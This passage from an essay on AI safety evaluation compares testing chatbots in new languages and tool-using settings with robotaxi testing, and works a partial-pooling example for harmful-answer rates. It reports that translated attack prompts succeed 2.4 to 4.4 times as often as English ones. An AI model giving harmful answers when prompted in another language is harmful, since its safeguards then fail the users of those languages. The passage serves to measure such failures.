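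Settings are also harder to list for chatbots than for self-driving cars, because the subjects people raise have no obvious boundary, while engineers can at least name rain, snow and unprotected left turns. Testers can sample real conversations instead of making a list, much as a supervised pilot samples driving in a new city, but the sample covers only conversations that have already happened.

Partial pooling could work better for languages than for Waymo's five cities, because *How I Aligned Your Model* covers up to 59 languages, enough to estimate how much they differ. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in the average language, with a standard deviation of 3 points between languages. In a new language, it gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 prompts. Chance alone gives a 100-prompt test a standard deviation of 3 points, so the new result and the average get equal weight,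 and the estimate is 15%. With 1,000 prompts, the new language's own result would get 91% of the weight. Pooling is most useful when translators or human graders are scarce, because otherwise the extra 900 prompts cost little.

Tests of these models are evidence against the belief that a new setting is no worse than the old one, both for new languages, where translated prompts succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English ones, and for agents that use tools. An assessor could instead adopt a weaker belief, such as that the harmful-answer rate is at most five times the English one. That would cover the averages for those four models, but not necessarily their worst languages. A developer can check such a belief directly with a few hundred prompts and a native speaker, and so has much less excuse than a robotaxi operator for leaving it untested.
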